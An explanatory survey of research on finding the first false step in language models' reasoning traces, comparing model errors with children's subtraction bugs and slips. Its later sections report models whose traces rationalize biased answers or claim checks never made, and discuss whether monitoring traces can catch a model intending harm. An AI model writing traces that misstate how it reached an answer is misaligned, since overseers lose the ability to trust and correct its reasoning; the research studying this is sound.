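# Localizing failed steps in chain-of-thought traces to classify reasoning errors

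## Reasoning traces, first errors, slips and systematic faults

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. When the answer is wrong, a reader can look for the first false step and try to classify the mistake as a lapse, which may not recur, or a wrong method, which will give wrong answers again. Researchers use this analysis to score, train and oversee models. The distinction between a lapse and a wrong method comes from earlier studies of schoolchildren's arithmetic.

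### How a model produces a trace

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It handles the text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In one run, called a forward pass, the network takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one token using those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

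Suppose a model is partway through a subtraction and has just written "13 − 8 =". The next forward pass takes the question and everything written so far as input and outputs a 5, which becomes part of the input to every later pass. If the pass had output a 6, that would also have become part of the input, with nothing to mark it as wrong.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or scratchpad, is the text a model generates between the question and its final answer. A model that writes a 500-token trace runs 500 forward passes before it answers, whereas a model that answers immediately runs only the passes that produce the answer.

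Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how developers train models to write such traces. The model gets a question, generates a series of intermediate tokens, and then gives an answer in a marked place. A checker tests the answer, and training makes the sequences that ended in correct answers more likely and the others less likely. The intermediate steps typically aren't scored separately, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that they are right. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that models perform better on many tasks when they write a trace first, but they object to the word "reasoning" because it suggests that the text shows how the model got to its answer. The term "reasoning trace" need not imply this if it is used only as a label for the text.

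Kambhampati and colleagues report that OpenAI hides the trace of its model o1 and sometimes shows a cleaned-up summary instead, while DeepSeek shows the full trace of its model R1, which often runs to pages even for simple problems. Other models can fall between these two in how much they show. Anyone who analyses a newer model therefore has to establish whether they are reading the trace or a summary, because a false sentence in a summary may come from the summarizing rather than the reasoning.

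Some studies avoid the problem by asking models to show their working. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave 79 hard physics questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for numbered steps and a boxed final answer. The resulting 237 traces are in a convenient form, but they are solutions written for a reader and may not match whatever the models generated beforehand.

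### The first false step

A step can be a numbered line, a sentence, an equation or a single call to a calculator. Annotators choose the unit to suit the material. Number the steps of a trace from 1 to T, and let E_t be 1 if step t is false and 0 if it is not. The first false step is then

t_err = min{t : E_t = 1},

the smallest t for which E_t equals 1. In a trace of six steps where steps 3, 4 and 6 are false, t_err is 3. The number carries no information about how many false steps come later, or whether they come from the same mistake. If no step is false, there is no minimum to take and t_err has no value.

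The formula comes from *ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models to solve mathematics problems with a calculator. Its E_t covers false steps and also unreliable ones, such as a missing calculator call or a badly formed transition from one action to the next. *ARCHER* also divides t_err by T to put traces of different lengths on one scale, so a value of 0.5 means that the trace first went wrong halfway through.

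Yeadon and colleagues count a step as false when it commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics involved, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. This includes writing a wrong equation. A trace can try and then drop an approach that doesn't help, such as conservation of energy, without making a false step, provided it applies the approach correctly. If it applies conservation of energy incorrectly, that step is false even though the approach is later abandoned. A plausible claim does not count as false merely because its proof is missing.

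Under this rule, the annotator marks where the written argument first becomes unsound. Yeadon and colleagues chose not to ask which step was most responsible for the final answer, because that requires a second, less reliable judgement. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) and *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead target the originating error, which may come before the step where the failure becomes visible.

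### Bugs and slips in children's subtraction

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published studies of pupils' errors in multi-digit subtraction. VanLehn later wrote in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that they had found a surprisingly large variety of bugs, meaning small, local misconceptions that produce systematic errors.

The method behind this work was to simulate pupils' errors. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) broke subtraction into sub-procedures, such as borrowing from the next column or recalling that 13 − 8 is 5, and wrote faulty versions of them. A computer could swap in a faulty version, run the whole procedure on a pupil's test, and compare its wrong answers with the pupil's.

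Take 403 − 158. The table works it in four ways, column by column from the right.

| Way of working | Units | Tens | Hundreds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct borrowing | 13 − 8 = 5 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 245 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 8 − 3 = 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 355 |
| Adds ten when needed, takes nothing from the left | 13 − 8 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 355 |
| Correct borrowing with one lapse | 13 − 8 = 5 | 9 − 5 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 235 |

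A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger never borrows, and so writes 57 for 81 − 38 (the right answer is 43) and 14,222 for 15,300 − 9,522 (the right answer is 5,778). This is a systematic fault, or bug. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) held that saying a pupil has a bug means predicting both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. They would not say that a bug existed until it generated the answers to an entire test. They thought that many bugs begin when a pupil with an incomplete procedure gets stuck, for instance when trying to borrow from a zero, and improvises a way to continue.

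The last row of the table shows a slip instead. The pupil borrows correctly but writes 3 for 9 − 5, then gets the next problem of the same kind right. Brown and VanLehn describe slips as unintentional. Intention is an awkward notion to apply to a language model, so for models it is better to define a slip by performance, as an isolated failure to carry out a procedure that the model otherwise performs correctly. Telling a slip from a systematic fault therefore takes more than one problem.

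It is not settled how many of children's errors come from bugs. Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, built a set of rules for subtraction and produced errors by leaving rules out or adding rules from other arithmetical tasks. On more than 1,500 problems worked by ten-year-olds, this accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that were not misremembered number facts. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, reported that programs that diagnose subtraction errors had failed on about half of the children. If many errors remain unexplained even in subtraction, a small skill with a few standard methods, a short list of bugs probably won't cover the errors a language model makes in physics.

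### What written working adds to the answer

Two of the faulty procedures in the table give 355, because 8 − 3 equals 13 − 8 and 5 − 0 equals 10 − 5. The pupil's working is needed to tell them apart. If the pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger, t_err is 1, because the pupil computes 8 − 3 in the units column instead of borrowing a ten and computing 13 − 8, even though the resulting 5 is the right digit. If the pupil adds tens without taking them from anywhere, the units column is correct and t_err is 2, because the pupil starts the tens column from 10 instead of the 9 left after borrowing.

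One could also argue that this second mistake began a column earlier, when the pupil did not take the ten away. The pupil had not yet written anything false, so the originating error and the first false step can differ even in a three-column subtraction.

Without the working, the teacher would have to set another problem and hope that the answer distinguishes the two rules. The problem 81 − 38 would, because the answer is 57 under one rule and 53 under the other. Brown and colleagues turned this search into a game called BUGGY, in which teachers questioned a simulated pupil. In one session the pupil's first sum was 17 + 5 = 13. The teachers guessed that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit within the same column, so that 12 became 3. This rule explains the first answer, but it gives 51 for 21 + 39, and the simulated pupil answered 15. A pupil who adds up all the digits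 would give both answers.

Seeing a pupil's written working can keep a teacher from misdiagnosing an error. Brown and colleagues describe a boy who, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the digit to be carried and forgot the units. For much of a school year his teacher thought his errors were random. On a word problem about a family's car journey, he correctly worked out that he had to add 2,975 and 1,828, but his rule gave 3,191. He had done the sum on a scratch sheet, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, wrongly concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic.

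### Correct answers, valid traces and faithful traces

Before reading a language model's trace like the boy's scratch sheet, we need to distinguish three properties that discussions of reasoning traces often conflate. An answer is correct if it is the right answer to the question. A trace is valid if every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, which a competent reader can check from the text alone. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Reading the text isn't enough to establish faithfulness, because faithfulness also depends on what happened inside the network.

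A trace can contain a false step and still end in a correct answer. Of the 237 traces that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 130 had a correct answer and no false step, 24 had a correct answer and a false step, and 83 had a wrong answer and a false step. The 24 traces make up about 16 per cent of those with correct answers. A model can reach the right result through a remembered item, a lucky guess, or an error whose effect cancels out.

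The label "no false step" is slightly weaker than "valid", because the annotation rules allow unsupported but plausible claims. The correctness label is only as reliable as the answer key, and in 16 of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, the supplied answer was wrong or physically impossible.

None of these counts measures faithfulness. A model that saw 403 − 158 in training might simply recall 245 and still write out the borrowing correctly, column by column. The answer is correct and the trace is valid, but the trace is not faithful, because the borrowing played no part in the result. If the tens column of that trace read "10 − 5 = 4" and the final answer were still 245, the answer would be correct but the trace would be neither valid nor faithful. A model that actually subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and writes down exactly those steps,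 ends with 355 and a trace that is invalid but faithful.

A faithful but wrong trace is useful for diagnosis because its first false step shows where the procedure goes wrong, and the form of that step shows how. Researchers disagree about whether real models' traces are faithful in this way. One argument that they are is that each written step is fed back as input and is available to everything that comes after it. Kambhampati and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same mechanism. They argue that when R1 writes "aha" in the middle of a trace, no sudden change of internal state lies behind the word, and the next forward pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token of input. If they are right, a reader who finds the first false step has found a flaw in the text but may have learned little about where or how the model failed.

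## The case for reading a trace as a record of the model's procedure

The main reason to treat a trace as a record of procedure is that models fail at many tasks when they cannot write out their steps. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces help. Researchers who read traces for errors also hold that on a hard enough task the model reaches its answer through the written steps, so a false step is a fault in the procedure as well as in the text.

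### Scratchpads and early error analysis

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) noted that language models could write simple programs but struggled to add long numbers. They attributed this partly to the single forward pass, which does a fixed amount of computation however hard the sum is. They therefore trained models to write the steps of a method into a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model wrote the digit 6 with a carry of 1, then the digit 8 with no carry, and finally 86.

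The training sums had up to eight digits. On sums with nine and ten digits, models that answered directly failed completely, while models with scratchpads improved with size. To test whether the gain came from the extra information in worked training steps, Nye and colleagues took models trained with scratchpads and trained them further to answer directly. They saw no significant benefit, so the gain seemed to depend on writing the steps when answering.

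The scratchpads also helped the researchers find common errors. In one experiment, a model had to trace a short Python program line by line and finish with the value of a variable called "output". Its accuracy on that final value was roughly zero. The traces showed that the model kept using the variable's earlier name, v0, in the last line. When the researchers looked for v0 instead, the model got 26.5 per cent of the programs right, compared with 11 per cent for direct answers. From the original score alone, this consistent labelling error looked like an inability to follow programs.

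In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write traces by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without extra training. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. They called the trace "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that could help people find where the reasoning went wrong, but added that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

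They then read 50 wrong traces from another Google model, LaMDA 137B, and sorted them by the change that would make each one correct. A small repair, such as correcting a calculation or adding one missing step, was enough in 46 per cent. The other 54 per cent had major faults of understanding or coherence. In a further 45 wrong traces from PaLM 62B, they counted 20 misunderstandings, 18 single missing steps and 7 other errors. The larger PaLM 540B avoided a substantial portion of each kind. One problem gave a grocery bill of $40, a 25 per cent fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip. The smaller model left out the tip and got $53, while the larger model included it and got $57.

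Wei and colleagues thought this was consistent with larger models acquiring skills of understanding and logic. But a repair category describes the text, so a trace that omits the tip needs the same repair, one added sentence, whether the model overlooked the tip in the question or wrongly assumed the bill included it.

Calculation errors allowed a more direct test. The researchers ran the equations in each trace through a calculator and carried the corrected results forward. LaMDA's accuracy rose from 14.3 to 17.8 per cent on GSM8K, and from 57.9 to 69.3 per cent on an easier collection of word problems. Where this corrected the final answer, the model had set up the right calculation and made only arithmetic mistakes.

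They also tested whether the content of the steps mattered. When LaMDA wrote a row of dots instead of a trace, it scored 6.4 per cent on GSM8K, about the same as the 6.5 per cent it scored with no trace. When it wrote the trace after the answer, it scored 6.1 per cent. The comparison with dots is slightly unfair, because the number of dots matched the length of the equation, which gave the model fewer extra forward passes than a full trace in words. Still, the results suggest that the model used something in the written steps.

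### The necessity argument

The theoretical argument starts from the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer below, at the current token and at earlier ones. Information can therefore move only up the stack or forward along the text. A result from a high layer can reach a low layer only if the model writes it as a token, which enters the bottom of the stack on the next pass.

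Suppose one pass can carry out at most four steps in sequence, each of which needs the result of the step before, and a task has twelve. No single pass can finish the task, but the model can finish it in three. It writes the result of step four on the first pass, starts from there and writes the result of step eight on the second, and reaches the answer on the third. A network with more layers could do more steps per pass, but a long enough task would still exceed its limit.

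If the model writes a wrong value for step four, the next pass starts from that value. That pass can't redo the first four steps and also do four new ones. The model could rework the value over several more passes, but only by writing more tokens. This holds whether the network computed the wrong value or the sampler happened to pick an unlikely token. On such a task, a wrong token is a wrong intermediate result, and the procedure failed at the first false step.

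### How much fits in one forward pass

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this argument. They represent the network's computation as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, which is the largest number of operations that must be done one after another. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only 3, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair.

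For a network f_θ with S parameters, they define

Depth(f_θ) = min_C max_P Length(P),

where C ranges over the circuits that compute the same function as the network, and P over the paths through each circuit. The definition takes the minimum because a network may reach by a long route what a shallower circuit could compute. It admits only circuits whose size is polynomial in S. Otherwise a gigantic lookup table of inputs and outputs could make a very deep computation count as shallow.

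To apply this to a language model, an analyst has to mark the points in the computation that a person can interpret. For each such point u, let f_θ^u be the function that computes it from the nearest interpretable points before it. The opaque serial depth is then

max_u Depth(f_θ^u),

the depth of the deepest stretch of computation that a person cannot follow. If every token counts as interpretable, this is the depth of one forward pass. It grows as O(L(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width of the network's internal vectors.

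Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 4370 + 8 log₂ T per pass for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4370 + 8 × 15 = 4490. The bound for the far larger Gemma 3 27B is 11,662, only about 2.6 times as high. A 500-token trace takes 500 passes, which raises the 1B model's bound to about 2.2 million.

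The necessity argument needs both an upper bound on what a model can do in one pass and a lower bound on the depth a task requires. The lower bound is much harder to get. Complexity theorists have candidates, such as some planning problems, but the results rest on unproven conjectures and concern how difficulty grows with input size. A three-digit subtraction needs far fewer than 4,490 sequential operations, so the upper bound cannot explain why a model would need a trace for one. The models that failed at ten-digit addition were presumably also far from any such limit. For ordinary tasks, what a model has learned to do in one pass probably matters more than what its layers could do in principle.

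The bound also depends on the network's design. If a model fed back internal vectors that nobody could interpret, instead of tokens, its opaque depth would be multiplied by the number of such steps. The bound seems fairly stable for conventional designs. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) define a related measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* and find that, across models with public weights, it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

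### Traces that a model needs and traces it happens to write

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) are concerned with oversight, particularly whether someone reading a trace could catch a model that intends harm. They conclude from the necessity argument only that when a model cannot do a task without a trace, the trace must contain information the model uses. They distinguish such tasks from those on which the model merely tends to write out its reasoning. On those, the trace may still be informative, but the model could do just as well without it.

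They also hold that people can, by default, understand the traces of current models because training on human writing teaches models to use words roughly as people do. The architecture does not ensure this. They add that some relevant reasoning may never appear in the trace, even on hard tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise treats the trace as a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks, and warns that changes in training or architecture could end this.

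A false step is therefore stronger evidence about the model when the model cannot solve the problem without a trace. Results from Wei and colleagues roughly show which problems those were for PaLM 540B. On one-step word problems it scored 94.1 per cent with or without a trace, so a false step there might have had no bearing on how it got its answers. On problems with several steps it scored 42.2 per cent without a trace and 94.7 per cent with one. Korbak and colleagues expect that models that can do more reasoning internally will need traces for fewer tasks.

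### Comparing written steps with internal states

The necessity argument cannot establish that the written steps match what happens inside a network. In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a setting for comparing the two. Their program generates word problems, called iGSM, each with a graph of which quantities depend on which. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small by retaining only the remainder after division by 23. In one easy problem, the task is to find how many backpacks Central High has.

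| Quantity | Working | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| School daypacks in each dance studio | given | 17 |
| Messenger backpacks in each film studio | given | 13 |
| Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 |
| School daypacks in each film studio | 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 | 9 |
| All backpacks in each film studio | 9 + 13 = 22 | 22 |
| All backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 |

The problem also describes the studios at another school, Riverview High. The answer does not depend on these facts, so the reference solution leaves them out. The program states the facts in random order, and a solver has to work out which ones matter and in what order to use them.

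Ye and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on such problems and their shortest solutions. A 12-layer network trained on solutions of up to 21 operations solved 99.5 per cent of new problems of that length and 84.3 per cent of problems with 32 operations. The researchers kept the solution patterns of the test problems out of the training data, so the network could not have memorized them. Its correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary quantities, so Ye and colleagues inferred that it worked out which quantities it needed before it began to write.

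They tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that try to recover a fact from a network's internal activations. They froze the trained network, cut the text off at a chosen point and added the name of a quantity. They then trained a linear classifier, along with a small adjustment to the input layer, to answer one of six questions:

- whether the answer depends on the quantity;
- whether the quantity depends on another named quantity;
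- whether the solution has already computed it;
- what its value is;
- whether the next sentence could compute it from what is already known;
- whether the next sentence could compute it and the answer also depends on it.

Before the network wrote any of its solution, the probe predicted whether the answer depends on a quantity with 99.6 per cent accuracy on 21-operation problems and 95.5 per cent on 32-operation problems. During the solution, other probes could recover which quantities the network had already computed and their values. Probes on an untrained network did worse, so the information came largely from the network's training rather than from fitting the probe.

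These results support reading the written arithmetic as a record of the network's progress. They also show that the trace omits part of the procedure, because the network chose which quantities to compute without writing anything about the choice. This hidden planning seems to need many layers. On 32-operation problems, a narrow 20-layer network scored 87.4 per cent and a 4-layer network with more parameters scored 27.3 per cent, although both wrote out their solutions. Ye and colleagues note that training on solutions that spell out the planning would remove the need for so many layers.

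They then examined the network's mistakes, replacing the question after generating each problem to get more unnecessary steps. In correct solutions to 32-operation problems of this kind, the network computed 1,566 quantities that it did not need. Before the first step, the probe had misclassified 76 per cent of them as necessary, so a reader with access to the internal state could often have predicted these unnecessary steps. But the steps were not false, so these solutions have no first false step to find.

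The evidence on wrong solutions is more mixed. The first wrong quantity was typically one that the network tried to compute before it had the inputs. On 32-operation problems, the probe taken just before that step wrongly classified the quantity as ready and needed in 354 of 671 cases, or 53 per cent. The share ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent across test conditions, whereas the same probe was wrong on less than 3 per cent of quantities overall. These figures suggest that about half of the errors come from mistaken internal states, rather than most of them, as Ye and colleagues conclude. In the remaining cases, the probe gave the right classification and the network still wrote the wrong step.

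They call many of these mistakes systematic because the mistakes arise in the network's internal state rather than from the random choice of tokens. This does not show that they are systematic faults of the kind Brown and Burton found in children, because nobody has derived a wrong rule from them and used it to predict answers to new problems. A companion paper, Part 2.2, builds on the finding to improve accuracy.

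iGSM is also a favourable case. The training solutions were all correct and all in one format, and yet Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found invalid traces with 31.6 per cent of the correct answers on their hardest problems.

### Necessary tokens and their meaning

A model's dependence on its trace does not establish what the tokens mean. A model could add one to every digit it writes in its working and subtract one when it uses the digit later. For 403 − 158, starting from the units column, it would write 6, 5 and 3 where the correct digits are 5, 4 and 2, and then answer 245. If it could not finish without those digits, the trace would be necessary in the full sense of the argument, but a reader would still place the first false step in the units column, where no computation had failed.

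Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use tokens in ways people cannot decode, but they think training on human text mostly prevents this in current models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree but point out that training for correct answers favours any tokens that help, whether or not a person would understand them. They expect human text to remain the stronger influence in current models, though much more training for correct answers could change that. One test they describe is to reword a trace without changing its meaning to a person. If the model then does worse, it may have been relying on something other than that meaning, although unfamiliar wording can also lower performance.

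Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that a step with its ordinary meaning may still give a result without the method behind it. They add that language models often imitate written human reasoning, so the trace can explain the method too. How much of the method it explains depends on what the model spells out.

The argument also does not establish which tokens the model needs. A model may write a 500-token trace for a task that requires two intermediate results, and the first false step may be in a sentence that nothing later depends on. To find the steps that affect what follows, researchers have to change the content of the trace and observe what the model does next.

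## The case against reading procedures off traces

Some researchers doubt that readers can infer a model's procedure from its trace. The trace may omit what determined the answer, or it may help the model even though its steps do not lead to the answer.

### Influences that traces leave out

The early evidence came from prompts that researchers had deliberately biased. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a prompt's wording can push a model towards an answer while its trace gives other reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained to write long traces also leave out things that influenced their answers.

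These studies left open whether the same thing happens with ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,834 pairs of factual questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared. One pair is "Is the Ajay River south of the Salar de Arizaro?" and "Is the Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River?" The answers are no and yes, because the river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina.

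Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126. A typical trace for the first question contains the correct reasoning that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern. A trace for the second contains the claim that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

For the main count, Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers per question from each of 15 models. They called a pair of questions unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean.

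By this measure, 13.49 per cent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6.54 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rates were much lower for models that write long traces, at 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. These lowest rates are hard to interpret because two annotators estimated 1.5 to 2 per cent of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering. A few badly worded questions could account for all of R1's unfaithful pairs, but not for all of GPT-4o-mini's.

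A larger thinking budget did not always improve faithfulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful with 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. It often declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget, but sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no with the larger one.

The cause of this pattern is less certain. The order of the names might change which facts the model recalls, and the model might then actually derive its answer from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think rationalization is more likely, partly because probes could predict some of the bias from the model's internal state before it wrote any reasoning. They also report that in a median of 18 per cent of unfaithful pairs, the model kept its facts and changed its argument. That figure comes from an automated classifier, and human annotators confirmed only about a third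 of the argument changes it flagged.

A reader who sees only one trace is likely to misdiagnose the error. In the second trace about the salt flat, the first false step is the claim about continents, which looks like a misconception about the word "south". But Brown and VanLehn required a bug to predict answers to other problems, and this supposed misconception doesn't predict the model's answer when the question is reversed. The model's tendency to answer "no", which appears in neither trace, does predict which questions it will get wrong, so it is closer to a systematic fault.

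### Unsupported steps in mathematics

A trace can also hide the lack of an argument. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and examined only the solutions with correct answers. They looked for plainly illogical steps that the written solution relied on and the model never acknowledged as illogical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked out candidate steps, and a researcher reviewed them by hand.

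In one example, the task was to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2. The final answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination.

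Under the rule that Yeadon and colleagues use, the claim about n ≥ 2 would not count as false just because its proof is missing. The claim to have examined the constraints would count as false, because it misdescribes the trace's earlier steps. An annotator who dismissed that claim as a figure of speech would find no false step.

The reviewer confirmed such shortcuts in 13 of 69 correct solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 5 of 114 with it, and 2 of 172 from R1. When Claude without extended thinking judged its own solutions in a separate conversation, it marked a step as illogical in all 13. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the stronger models are aware of the errors they leave unmentioned. However, Claude also marked steps in 40 solutions where the reviewer had not confirmed a shortcut, so it may simply have marked steps too readily.

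### Search traces in mazes

Traces in ordinary language are hard to check automatically. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this difficulty by training models to write out the steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a maze. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has dealt with. It scores each cell n as

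f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. A cell four moves from the start, and three rows and two columns from the goal, scores 4 + 5 = 9. The algorithm repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list.

Each training example had a 30 × 30 maze, its A* trace, and the path. The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained on 500,000 such examples. To check a model's trace, the researchers wrote a program that replays each operation and stops at the first illegal one, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that was never opened. It stops there because one illegal operation can make many later ones illegal too.

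A model trained on mazes without loops found a correct path in 79.9 per cent of new mazes of that kind, and 97.7 per cent of those paths came with valid traces. A model trained on maps with randomly placed walls found a path in 56.2 per cent, with valid traces for 81.1 per cent. Correct paths were less likely to come with valid traces on longer problems. In a smaller experiment, models trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens produced valid traces for 87.9 per cent of their correct paths on new problems in that range, but for only 51.8 per cent on problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

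Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze. Models trained on these swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but on mazes without loops they found a correct path 83.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than models trained on matching traces. Models trained without traces found one 10.0 per cent of the time. On the maps with random walls, models trained on swapped traces found a correct path 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 per cent for models trained on matching traces.

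Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, didn't reliably make the traces more valid. For the model trained on random walls, the share of paths that were correct rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of those correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. For the model trained on mazes without loops, both figures rose.

These models probably did not learn A*, although they wrote their traces in its notation. Valmeekam and colleagues report that a model trained on mazes without loops solved only 5 of 100 grids with no maze, where A* would go almost straight to the goal. Someone who read the traces as a record of the model's procedure would have predicted near-perfect performance.

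The swapped-trace result is less secure than it looks, though. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a larger model already pretrained on ordinary text, training on the correct traces worked better than training on swapped ones for all five kinds of maze. For four of the five, training on swapped traces was also less effective than training on paths alone. The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, but the results show only that a model can do well after training on irrelevant traces, not that those traces helped.

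### Why an irrelevant trace might help

Kambhampati and colleagues use the maze experiments to support a broader position. They hold that treating intermediate tokens as thoughts is wishful, has little evidence behind it, creates false confidence and may send research in fruitless directions. As an alternative, they propose that a trace works like an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA such that

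P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T)),

where LLM(x) is the model's output for input x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. In words, the model is more likely to solve the task with the extra text than without it. Training would then teach the model to produce useful additions for itself, and nothing in the inequality requires them to make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative. It is also very broad, because a perfectly sound derivation would satisfy the inequality too.

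Traces can improve a model's performance without being readable or correct. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first version of R1, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it on curated English traces. In work by Bhambri and colleagues, R1's long traces were the best training material for smaller models, but people rated them lowest for interpretability. In the same line of work, smaller models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better at question answering than models trained on correct traces.

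The position of Kambhampati and colleagues has limits that matter for error analysis. They address what people can read from a trace and leave aside research on how the tokens help the model. They also exclude calls to outside tools, which have a meaning independent of the model, so their objection does not cover a malformed calculator call of the kind that *ARCHER* counts as an error. They allow that a trace can be interpretable, but argue that this may be an accident of training on human text, and that more training for correct answers alone could remove it. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in its model GPT-6 Astra.

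### Right answers with invalid traces

Mazes differ greatly from the word problems researchers usually use to study reasoning, so Puduppully and colleagues returned to iGSM, a dataset of generated school math problems that Ye and colleagues had used to argue that a network plans its solutions. They trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, each with a correct solution that contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, up to 23 operations.

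After parsing a trace, their program makes four checks:

- the trace defined every name before using it;
- each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes;
- the arithmetic is right, modulo 23;
- the trace ends with the quantity that the question asks for.

In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 ilea and as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, or 16 modulo 23. A trace that adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea also gets 16, but it fails the second check because it uses the wrong 21. The pupil who gets the right units digit by computing 8 − 3 makes a similar mistake.

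| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 4,096 | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of these invalid traces that fail only against the problem | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

The last row matters most to someone looking for the first false step. At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid traces were well formed and internally consistent, and a reader could find their faults only by comparing them with the problem. The program found no arithmetic errors in the 750, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted every trace that could be parsed.

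In 377 of the 384 traces, a step used the wrong quantity, but the final answer was still correct, usually by coincidence. In 234 of them, the wrong quantity, or the result computed from it, had the same value as the right one. In 119, the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero, and in 20, the wrong value fed into the final answer without changing it. In the other 4, the trace never used the value again.

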